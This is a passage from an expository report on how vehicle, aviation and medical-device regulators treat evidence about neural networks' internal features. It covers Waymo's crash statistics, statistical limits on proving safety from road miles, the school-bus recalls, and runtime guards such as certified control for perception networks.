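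Priyadershi and colleagues, all at NVIDIA, read the requirements more strictly. They interpret the cause-and-effect chain as requiring causal evidence in Judea Pearl's sense, meaning evidence of what would happen if someone changed one variable and left the rest alone. They derive 19 criteria from this reading and three other safety documents. They then score six explanation methods on whether their output could meet each criterion even in principle, giving two points for yes, one for partly and none for no.

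On hazard identification, which has four criteria and a maximum of eight points, structural causal models score eight and the best method outside the causal group scores three. A structural causal model is a diagram whose arrows show which variables affect which others, and it lets an engineer calculate the effect of changing one. SHAP, the most common method in the survey by Kuznietsov and colleagues, ranks inputs by their contribution to the output. Even an accurate ranking doesn't show how the variables affect one another.

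Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge that other readings of the clauses would favour no particular method. They also assigned the methods' scores themselves, and their own experiment shows that a good score guarantees little. They disturbed 1,996 real driving clips in seven ways, for example with fog or added brightness, and fitted a causal model to the results. At their strictest statistical threshold, the model linked only three of the seven disturbances to a change in the car's path, while a simple comparison of clean and disturbed clips found effects for all seven.

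None of the six methods searches a network for learned features. Ablation is an intervention, so it would partly satisfy the strict reading, but it covers only the middle of the chain, from feature to detection. An engineer who switches off the dark-cloth feature and sees the pedestrian's bounding box disappear must still show which people on the road fail to activate that feature and what the car does when the box is missing.

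ISO lists the specification as due for revision, so it will not last long in its present form. On 7 October 2026 the responsible committee registered ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, a project for a full international standard with general requirements for any AI technology. It registered a companion part on vocabulary the same day. Later parts are to set requirements specific to machine learning. Work began in June 2026 on two technical reports, DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. The second might include ways to measure the quality of an explanation, but ISO's technical reports provide information rather than requirements.

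### Stop signs at 80 metres

Hawkins, a safety-case specialist at the University of York, wrote the use-case document for BSI, the British standards body. The document applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a network that finds traffic signs in camera images. It is a good guide to the evidence that someone close to the standard considers natural.

The argument starts with the vehicle. Safety engineers decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, then consider how many signs the car will meet, how fast it may be going and how well it brakes in bad conditions. From this they derive three requirements for the network:

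- It must detect a stop sign on the planned path, in the right place, in 95% of the frames in which one exists within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it must not report one with a probability above 99% in any frame.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

At 50 km/h the car covers 80 metres in just under six seconds, so a camera taking 30 images a second would deliver about 170 frames. With a miss rate of 5%, the car would practically never overlook a stop sign altogether if the misses were independent, but they may not be. If testers compute the 95% over all frames, a detector could pass by finding 19 out of 20 signs in every frame and never finding the other one. Misses will cluster like this if the network depends on something that a particular sign lacks.

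Hawkins turns the three requirements into one score, mean average precision, which combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its boxes are right and how well they fit. The score must be at least 0.90, and must not fall below that across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. The training data must represent each viable combination of these conditions. If all 1,728 combinations are viable, covering each one for all 43 classes of sign in the data would take more than 74,000 images, and the collection has about 52,000. Hawkins merges some rare classes and fills gaps with synthetic rain, fog and glare.

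The images come from German roads, although the car is meant for Britain, so Hawkins removes signs that British roads don't use. But Germans drive on the right, so stop signs will mostly appear on the right of the images. A network that had learned to use that position could do worse in Britain, where most stop signs are on the left. The internal test data is a fifth of the same collection, so it would contain the same cue and could not reveal the problem. Verification images from British roads could reveal it. An analysis of the network's features could too, possibly before anyone had collected those images.

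The evidence in the worked example consists of the derivation of the requirements, checks on the data, a log of development decisions and tests by people who had no part in building the model. The testers add images from the extremes of each range and combinations that human drivers find hard, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and low light. They also use DeepCert, a method that gradually increases a disturbance to find where the network starts to fail. The chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. DeepCert can also supply formal verification, a mathematical proof about the outputs for a whole range of inputs. Such a proof uses the network's weights, but it doesn't identify what the network has learned.

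The example includes no search for features, ablation or saliency map. It shows that a specialist could write a model argument for a sign detector, from the first requirement to verification, without evidence from inside the network. It doesn't prove that such evidence is unnecessary, because Hawkins warns that the document does not address every requirement.

### Who approves a car

In the United States, no authority approves a car before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test cars afterwards, investigate defects and order recalls. The standards specify what the vehicle must have and do. To meet the standard for automatic emergency braking, a car has to avoid a test dummy on a track, but the manufacturer decides how the software recognises the dummy.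 NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) describes a review of how 81 of these standards apply to automated vehicles. Because manufacturers certify their own cars, a federal official might first see evidence about a network's features during a crash investigation.

The European Union and many other countries use type approval, in which an authority and its technical experts assess a representative vehicle before sale. An assessor could therefore ask for evidence from inside the network at that stage. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires documents from the manufacturer as well as performance tests. According to the text on EUR-Lex, these documents must demonstrate that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios and throughout its lifetime. The manufacturer must make this argument and can choose what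 to include in it.

The United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules is now adopting a similar approach. In June 2026 it approved its first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They require an audited safety management system, credible test environments, monitoring after release and driving at least as good as a competent human's. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) adds that the manufacturer must submit a valid safety case. The new rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a session report archived in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) and the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

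The forum produced two texts because its members belong to two treaties. The Global Technical Regulation falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. It does not bind manufacturers directly, and NHTSA expects each signatory to begin its own process for adopting all or part of the text into national law. Under the parallel text, UN Regulation No. 185, participating countries recognise each other's type approvals. No. 185 is not yet in force, although UN News expected the new rules to take effect in about a month. The United Nations (2026) issued a treaty notice on 30 July that gives countries six months to object. The regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

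Officials are also drafting guidance on interpreting the two texts. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises one proposal, under which the guidance would state that its examples are not compulsory and that assessors should judge each safety case on its own merits. A manufacturer could then submit an analysis of a detector's features, but an assessor could hardly reject another manufacturer's case just because it lacked one.

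Assessors are probably not ready to judge such an analysis. GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* records that in March 2025 Germany and the United Kingdom proposed a UN working group on AI because approval authorities "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how manufacturers develop AI systems. The group is writing a reference document of guiding questions and answers. In April 2026 it drafted a list of risks for five stages, from specification to monitoring in use, and noted that current rules may need review to deal with testing and updating AI. The forum has since extended the group's mandate by a year, and the group's formal document is due in June 2027. Until then, assessors have no agreed way to tell good sparse-autoencoder features from bad ones.

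Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026) report in *ADAS L2 developments* that end-to-end driving models cannot fully satisfy current regulations, including UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance. Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law lets manufacturers apply for an exemption for technologies that the rules did not anticipate. Applicants must show with test results that the technology is at least as safe as the ordinary requirements demand. Article 39 requires these tests even though internal evidence could be most useful for end-to-end models, which may have no perception output to test.

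The United Kingdom is adding a separate step under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The government must authorise a vehicle as self-driving, and a company must take legal responsibility for how it drives. The vehicle must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally, to a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. The government plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. The Act defines safety by how the vehicle drives and does not mention how its perception works.

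### Aviation

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, goes further than the road authorities in asking for explanations. Its main text is a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. Level 1 covers systems that assist a human, such as one that points out a runway to a pilot. Level 2 covers systems that work with a human as a team and can take some decisions and actions under the human's oversight. The paper sets objectives, nearly all phrased with "should", which companies can use as a basis for discussing a project with EASA, but it is not law.

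Because engineers can't trace requirements to lines of code in a trained model, EASA proposes a substitute called learning assurance. The applicant defines the operating conditions, sets requirements for the data and checks the data against them. The applicant verifies the model after training and again once it runs on the aircraft's hardware, since converting it for that hardware can change its behaviour. The applicant should also estimate how far performance on new data may fall below performance in tests, and show that small changes in the input do not produce large changes in the output. An applicant can meet these objectives by controlling the data and measuring outputs.

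The provisions on explainability distinguish two audiences. Pilots and other users need explanations they can act on during a flight. Engineers, certification staff and accident investigators need explanations of the model for development or after an incident. The applicant should identify who in this second audience needs an explanation, describe what each of them needs, and document methods that meet those needs, either for the model as a whole or for individual outputs. A sparse autoencoder would qualify as a method for explaining the whole model, and a saliency map as a method for explaining an individual output. The guidance prescribes neither, so the applicant has to analyse activations only if the needs it has identified require it.

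EASA also asks that the system be able to monitor whether its inputs stay within the conditions for which the applicant has verified it, whether its outputs stay within their specified limits, and whether its confidence is high enough. SMIRK's second network, for example, checks inputs. None of these checks requires knowing which features the main network uses.

The provision that comes closest to asking about internals is in the guidance's part on human factors. It calls for systems that can build their own representation of the situation, so that human and machine can share an understanding of what is happening. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* applies this to the representation inside the network and looks for evidence of it in the activations. The provision allows that reading but does not require it. An explicit list of nearby aircraft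 and their positions is also a representation of the situation. Ordinary software could build such a list from a network's outputs, and inspectors could check it without examining the network's internals.

EASA has started turning the guidance into rules. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness, with acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. An acceptable means of compliance is one officially accepted way to meet a rule, and an applicant may propose another. The draft has no legal force, and EASA planned another proposal to fit the specifications into the rules for particular parts of aviation.

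SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are jointly writing an industry process standard, ARP6983 / ED-324. It was unfinished when EASA opened its consultation. It will be voluntary, but if authorities recognise it as a means of compliance, most manufacturers will probably follow it, as they do with existing standards for aviation software.

### Software that reads medical images

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates image-reading software as a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises doctors, if the doctor can review the basis of each recommendation. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so a developer can't escape regulation by making such a program easy to understand.

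Some of what the FDA asks for is binding. Its regulation on medical image analysers covers programs that direct a radiologist's attention to possible abnormalities. The developer must describe the algorithm's inputs, outputs, major components and limitations, and must test whether the program helps radiologists as intended. A description of the major components covers the design that engineers chose, such as one network that finds suspicious regions and a second that classifies them, but not what the second network learned to look for.

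The FDA has issued only advice on transparency. In June 2024 it published guiding principles with the British and Canadian regulators, advising developers to communicate a device's intended use, development and performance, and its logic when available. The logic of a deep network is usually not available. Draft guidance from January 2025 recommends that applications describe the model, its training data and its performance in different groups of patients. Results by group can show that a program works badly for some patients, but not which features cause the errors.

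| Document | Legal force | What it asks about internals |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary; under revision | Analysis of errors and insufficiencies; explainability only in informative annexes |
| US vehicle safety standards | Binding; manufacturers certify themselves | Nothing; they cover the vehicle's equipment and performance |
| EU regulation on fully automated vehicles | Binding for type approval | No specific method; the manufacturer must document safety |
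| UN Global Technical Regulation | Approved June 2026; needs national adoption | No specific method; a safety case |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Not yet in force; due end of January 2027 | No specific method; a safety case |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Law; full scheme planned for 2027 | Nothing; it covers how the vehicle drives |
| EASA guidance, second issue | Not binding | Explanations to suit identified needs; analysis of activations permitted |
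| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Consultation draft of November 2025 | Would turn the guidance into detailed specifications |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Voluntary; still a draft in November 2025 | A development process for machine learning |
| FDA regulation on image analysers | Binding | Major components and limitations, not learned features |
| FDA transparency principles | Not binding | The device's logic, when available |

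## The case for relying on tests and road miles

Most rules for approving cars concern what the vehicle does, and many safety engineers think this is the right approach. A pedestrian gets hurt because a car fails to brake, whatever features its network has learned. On this view, an assessor should measure how often the car behaves dangerously and leave the inside of the network to its developers.

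Outcomes are more objective than explanations. Two engineers can argue at length about whether a sparse-autoencoder feature stands for legs, but they will quickly agree on whether an airbag went off. Outcomes also reflect how all the car's parts work together. The 2024 seminar report *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues) calls a "safety metric for ML" a contradiction, because safety is a property of the whole system. A detector can miss a pedestrian without causing harm if the radar picks them up, and a perfect detector does not help if the planner ignores its output.

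Measuring outcomes also requires no theory of how the network works, and nobody has a complete one. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), engineers have to fall back on testing, partly because the methods that prove a network's robustness do not scale to large networks. This endorsement of testing is limited, because the report also predicts that interpretability and runtime monitoring will become more important.

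### Waymo's crash record

The best evidence for the behavioural view comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about 90% of them in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its number of crashes, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

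| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury, cars at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, one car running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

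The counts in the first two rows are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals come from a simple calculation that allows for chance in Waymo's counts but treats the human rates as exact. The reductions are large even at the pessimistic end of each interval.

These reductions depend on the choice of human benchmark. Waymo takes human crashes from police records and divides them by the miles people drive in the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. It also assumes that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers. Without that assumption, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, so the 95% reduction does not depend on it. The method comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only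 crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), an earlier study of 56.7 million miles.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, took a different approach to unreported crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of crashes that operators of driverless cars had to file with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the 736 crashes. Waymo's cars, driving without a human, had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%.

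For crashes with injuries, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The agreement is reassuring because the two methods handle unreported crashes differently, although both use crash reports and mileage supplied by Waymo. Teoh and colleagues' sample includes only one pedestrian crash (ratio 0.24, interval 0.03 to 1.69) and three cyclist crashes (ratio 1.19, interval 0.38 to 3.69), too few to reveal much about either group. Waymo's larger and later record is much more informative here. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but this figure is also based on few miles.

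Teoh and colleagues warn that having a lower crash rate than humans does not make a driverless car "safe". The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. British law will require a self-driving car to match a careful and competent driver, and Waymo's comparison with the human average can't show that its cars do. In simulations, Waymo compares its software with an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the road, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

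Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury figures. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 crashed Waymos had nobody inside, and 81% of those crashes damaged only property, compared with 55% when the car was occupied. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger. Empty cars can't explain the whole reduction, because they can still injure pedestrians, and crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle fell by 82% as well.

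In practice, regulators could not repeat the exercise for most other companies, because no national rule requires operators to report their mileage and Waymo's competitors publish little or none. Companies also black out parts of their crash descriptions, and sometimes all of them. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the organization's president said that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" and called for better federal data.

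The record also measures a whole service, including several kinds of sensor, detailed maps, a cautious planner and remote staff. Passengers care about how that whole service performs, but almost none of this evidence would apply if a supplier sold the same pedestrian detector for use in a car with a single camera.

### What a clean record can prove

Crash comparisons depend on counting crashes, and there may be none with the worst outcomes. The question is then how strongly their absence supports a claim of safety.

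Suppose a system has an unknown chance p of failing in each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

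This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, often called the rule of three. A detector that handles 3,000 independent encounters with pedestrians and misses nobody has a miss rate of at most 1 in 1,000, at that level of confidence. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show it. (The validation target in ISO 21448 is the same calculation, solved for the distance instead of the rate.)

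Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet does no worse, the fleet has to drive

3 ÷ (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years. Measuring the death rate precisely is much harder than bounding it. An estimate within 20% of the true value requires about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles.

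By June 2026 Waymo had driven almost 275 million miles, a distance that in 2016 seemed to rule out testing a driverless car to this standard on the road. But the company has not shown that its cars meet the standard. It doesn't publish fatal crashes as a separate category, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison. Even if nobody had died in any crash involving its cars, the upper bound on their death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is about the human average. That average covers every kind of American road, including the rural highways and freeways missing from Waymo's comparison.

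The calculation also assumes that the same system faces the same mix of conditions during the test and in later use. New software breaks that assumption. Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many releases. The company argues that researchers routinely pool versions of a safety technology and that smaller groups would contain too few crashes. Pooled miles are suitable for judging whether the service has been safer than human drivers so far, but they are much less convincing evidence about next month's release, for which Waymo relies on a separate safety case.

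Splitting the record would severely weaken the evidence. In October 2025, NHTSA put the fleet's pace at about 2 million miles a week. At that pace, a release in service for ten weeks would collect 20 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on its death rate would be 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human average.

Moving to a new city changes the driving conditions rather than the system. None of Waymo's cities in the comparison gets much snow, so neither the company's record nor the human benchmark covers driving in snow. The National Academies explain that learned systems are especially sensitive to such changes because training lowers the overall error rate partly by accepting more errors on rare cases. The error rate therefore rises wherever those cases are common. Developers of medical software often meet this problem when they train a system on images from a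 university hospital and another hospital then uses it for different patients, such as military veterans.

Trials can also differ from use because a safety driver is in the car. Troubitsyna and colleagues describe an industry practice called bootstrapping, in which a company drives some distance with a safety driver, extrapolates from the result, and then continues without the driver. The safety driver's confidence, the traffic and the weather all affect how comparable those miles are. After a crash, the company may argue, perhaps correctly, that it was extremely rare, that someone else caused it, or that the next software build fixes the problem. But one failure raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and a system with a fix is a new system, so its mile count starts at zero unless its developers can combine new tests with evidence about the old one.

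### Stopped school buses

In Texas, as in other American states, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. Waymo's fleet passed 100 million miles in July 2025, but that autumn some of its cars stopped for such buses and then drove on too early.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has long included a courtesy rule to avoid blocking priority vehicles such as buses. The rule was harmless until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software could classify a car that was correctly waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and would then move the car to clear the path.

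Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and continued before the stop arm had folded back. Engineers identified the cause in October and installed a fix in every affected car between 5 and 17 November. In December the company recalled the software, which had run on 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

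School-bus violations continued after the fix. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Koopman wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully addressed the issue. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after the fix and that schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since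 March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

Both sides of the argument over internal evidence can use this case. Supporters of the behavioural view can point out that the car had detected the bus, and that the 2025 fault came from prediction and planning. An engineer who examined only the perception network could have found a working school-bus feature and cleared the car. Observing the cars' behaviour revealed the fault within about a week of the release's broad deployment in mid-September.

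Crash statistics, however, did not reveal it. Nobody was hit, so these incidents do not appear anywhere in Waymo's comparison, although a driverless car passing children as they board a bus is obviously dangerous. The human benchmark would not have flagged them either, because five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin that morning. Anyone certifying by behaviour therefore has to choose which behaviour to count, and injuries are too rare and come too late to be the only measure.

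Two other recalls in 2026 concern situations that are also rare in the crash data. On faster roads, a Waymo could detect a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross and slow down but fail to stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a remedy. In the other recall, the cars could enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed, so Waymo restricted freeway driving. NHTSA says the planned remedy is software that detects when a car is in such a zone and avoids entering one. In the flood recall, as with the buses, the car detected the hazard but responded badly. The construction-zone recall seems to also involve a failure to recognize the hazard.

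### Counting what nobody has seen

A fleet's records can give an estimate of how often it will meet something new. The method goes back to Alan Turing's wartime work on codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose engineers sort N driving records into types of scenario, and N₁ of the types appear exactly once. The chance that the next record belongs to a type they have never seen is then roughly

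N₁ / N

With a million records and 200 types seen once, the chance is 200 in a million, or 0.02%.

If we set aside one of the million records at random, its type will be missing from the remaining 999,999 only if it was one of the 200 records that are alone in their type. The next record the fleet collects is in almost the same position as the one set aside, so it has almost the same chance of being of a new type.

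If each record covered one mile and had a 0.02% chance of being a new type, a fleet driving 2 million miles a week would at first encounter about 400 records of new types every week. Most of them would be harmless. Good–Turing estimation, as statisticians call this method, estimates how often new types appear but not how dangerous they are.

The estimate also depends on how engineers sort the records. If the labels distinguish only "pedestrian" from "cyclist", a person in a pale coat is counted under a type with millions of entries and never as new. A detector that relies on dark cloth treats pedestrians in dark and pale clothing differently, but the labels do not record that difference. Like the rule of three, the estimate holds only for driving that resembles the driving already on record.

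Philip Koopman, the UL 4600 contributor, raised a deeper objection to learning from the road in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018). Developers tend to assume they can make a car safe by driving it and fixing each dangerous surprise they find. Whether this works depends on how the remaining hazards are distributed. The invented figures below describe two fleets that each start with one dangerous surprise per 100,000 miles.

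| | A few common hazards | A heavy tail of rare ones |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown types of hazard | 10 | 100,000 |
| Frequency of each type | once per million miles | once per 10 billion miles |
| Surprises in the first 10 million miles | about 100 | about 100 |
| Types discovered | all 10 | about 100 |
| Share of the risk removed by fixing them | nearly all | 0.1% |

Both fleets drive the same number of miles and meet the same number of surprises. Fixes solve the problem in the first fleet, but the cars in the second are almost as dangerous after engineers fix a hundred hazards, because almost every surprise they meet would not recur for billions of miles.

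Developers can at least use Good–Turing estimation to tell which fleet they have. In the first fleet, each type of surprise appears about ten times, so hardly any appear only once. In the second, nearly all of the hundred types seen appear only once, so the estimated rate of new surprises is still 100 in 10 million miles, or one per 100,000. This estimate is a useful warning, but it doesn't help anyone find the other 99,900 types.

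Nobody yet knows how heavy the real tail is. Waymo has had three crashes with serious injury or death where human drivers would have had 58, which shows that its combined risk of such crashes is already low, including any risk from unidentified hazards. Koopman's objection is therefore strongest for outcomes too rare to measure from Waymo's record, especially deaths, and for companies that have driven far less.

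### Testing by scenario and simulation

Supporters of testing reply that developers don't have to wait for rare events. In scenario-based testing, engineers describe a situation, such as another car cutting in, and turn its details into adjustable numbers like speed, distance and angle. They then run thousands of versions, mostly in simulation, and concentrate on the ones most likely to end in a crash.

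Counting encounters instead of distance, as in the Annex C shortcut for pedestrian detectors, can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. If a car cuts in dangerously once per 1,000 miles, for example, 300,000 simulated cut-ins can stand in for 300 million miles on the road. Engineers can also rerun the whole set for every software release and for the layout of a new city, which deals with two of the main objections to counting miles.

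Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and ran simulations in which its software replaced one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is good evidence that the software does not repeat fatal human mistakes. But a collection of human crashes can't include mistakes that only a neural network would make, such as failing to see someone because of the colour of their coat.

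Simulation is also less reliable for testing perception than for testing planning. A simulator can test a planner by supplying the positions of nearby cars, but to test a detector it has to produce images, and the network may react to differences between rendered and real images that no person would notice. Borg and colleagues trained and tested SMIRK's detector in the same simulator, so it could have learned quirks of the rendering without lowering its test scores. Troubitsyna and colleagues list fidelity to the real world as an open problem in adding simulations to road evidence. They also point out that coverage is hard to define for a system that keeps changing in an open environment, which makes it hard to know when to stop testing.

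None of this removes the heavy tail of rare situations. Simulation lets engineers test known types of scenario far more often, and randomly combining known elements will sometimes produce a situation nobody had considered. But engineers still have to build those elements into the simulator and decide what counts as a failure. A simulated school bus could have exposed the fault in Waymo's August 2025 release before Waymo installed it in any car, if the test had kept the car waiting long enough for the courtesy rule to take effect and had counted driving on as a failure even when nobody was hit.

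## The case for guarding the network instead of explaining it

The Boeing 777 has a complex flight controller and a simpler one that uses the control laws of the older 747. The simpler controller keeps the aircraft within limits that engineers already understood, so nobody has to trust the complex one completely. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives this as an example of a common approach in safety engineering, which is to pair a component that is too complicated to verify with a simpler one that can overrule it.

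Some researchers want to treat learned perception the same way. They accept that engineers don't know what a pedestrian detector has learned, and they want to add a guard, a simpler and more trustworthy component that catches the detector's errors before anyone gets hurt. With a good enough guard, it would matter much less which features the detector uses.

### Trusting the network as little as possible

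Engineers normally demand a nearly complete understanding of how a critical component behaves. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning, and they don't think testing can make up for its absence. They propose designing the whole system so that its safety depends on the network as little as possible. For this they recommend defence in depth, in which a hierarchy of less complex systems guards the network. Some of these are conventional software that engineers can verify thoroughly.

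In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that attention has wrongly shifted from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI". An assessor who followed them would spend little time on a detector's features and a lot on what happens when it is wrong.

Guards could also greatly reduce testing. The hypothetical detector in the SOTIF example was allowed to miss at most one encounter in 10,000, and its developers needed about 37,000 encounters to show that it met this limit. With a guard added, the car is dangerous only if both the detector and the guard miss the same person. If their misses are independent, each may miss one person in 100, because 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Showing that each meets this looser limit would take about 440 encounters without a miss.

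### Certified control

It's hard to build such a guard for a car. Jackson and colleagues say it must be simple enough to verify, intervene only with good reason, and prevent collisions in a wide range of ordinary conditions. They argue that a conventional monitor can't meet all three requirements, using snow as an example.

A lidar measures distances by timing laser pulses, and in snow many pulses bounce off snowflakes close to the car. A monitor that brakes when a tenth of the measured distances are short can miss a motorcycle, which may cover less than a tenth of the view. With a threshold low enough to catch the motorcycle, the monitor could stop the car for snow on an empty road. Software that can tell snow from motorcycles would solve the problem, but it would make the monitor too complicated to verify.

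Certified control avoids this by giving the difficult work to the main controller and leaving the monitor only a check:

1. The controller interprets the scene with any software it likes, including neural networks, and proposes an action, such as driving on.
2. It assembles a certificate, which contains the proposed action and a selection of lidar points that support it. The lidar signs its data cryptographically, so the controller can choose points but can't invent or alter them. In snow, it leaves out the points it attributes to snowflakes.
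3. The monitor checks that every point lies beyond the car's stopping distance, that the points span the full width and height of the lane, and that no gap between neighbouring points exceeds a fixed limit.
4. If the certificate passes, the car carries out the action. Otherwise the monitor blocks it or substitutes a safer one.

This works because each returned pulse is physical evidence that the line from the lidar to the reflecting surface is clear. If the controller misclassifies a fallen branch as snow and discards its points, the certificate has a hole, so the gap check fails and the car stops. A controller error can cause a needless stop, but it can't hide an obstacle larger than the permitted gaps.

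Jackson and colleagues tried this on a model racing car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The monitor accepted certificates when the road behind the confetti was clear. When they rigged the controller to discard the cables, the monitor rejected the certificate. The monitor's code has 32 lines, compared with 2,162 for the controller, most of them in standard libraries. The researchers proved by hand that the 32 lines do what the specification requires, and an automated prover confirmed the geometric argument for up to 100 points.

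The proof covers gaps between laser points, and its value for pedestrians depends on how large those gaps are. In an earlier paper also called *Certified Control*, Chow, Richmond and colleagues give figures for one setting. The proof rules out obstacles wider than 3.5 cm at 3.7 m, but only those wider than 90 cm at 96 m, the stopping distance at 70 mph. At that range the monitor would detect a car but could miss a motorcycle. By the same geometry, it is certain to detect a person half a metre wide only within about 53 m.

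The monitor also checks only the lane ahead. It needs no labels, so it would not have been affected in Tempe when Uber's software kept relabelling Elaine Herzberg. But she was walking in from the side, and the monitor would have detected her only once she reached the car's lane, perhaps too late for the car to stop.

A more basic limit is that the controller must be able to produce a justification for its decision in a form the monitor can check. Jackson and colleagues call this their most fundamental assumption and contrast it with end-to-end learning.

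### Monitors for a perception network

Most runtime monitors for perception estimate whether the network's current output can be trusted, rather than trying to prove that an action is safe. The simplest ones check the input conditions. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-case templates for a British defence laboratory, give the example of a photocell that detects when the light is too poor to fly a drone. Such checks are easy to test, but they cover only conditions that someone has listed.

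Other monitors estimate the network's uncertainty. A detector's ordinary confidence score is not reliable enough for this, since networks can be confidently wrong. One remedy is to have the network output a second number, c, between 0 and 1, that represents its confidence. During training, the algorithm scores the network on

cP + (1 − c)T

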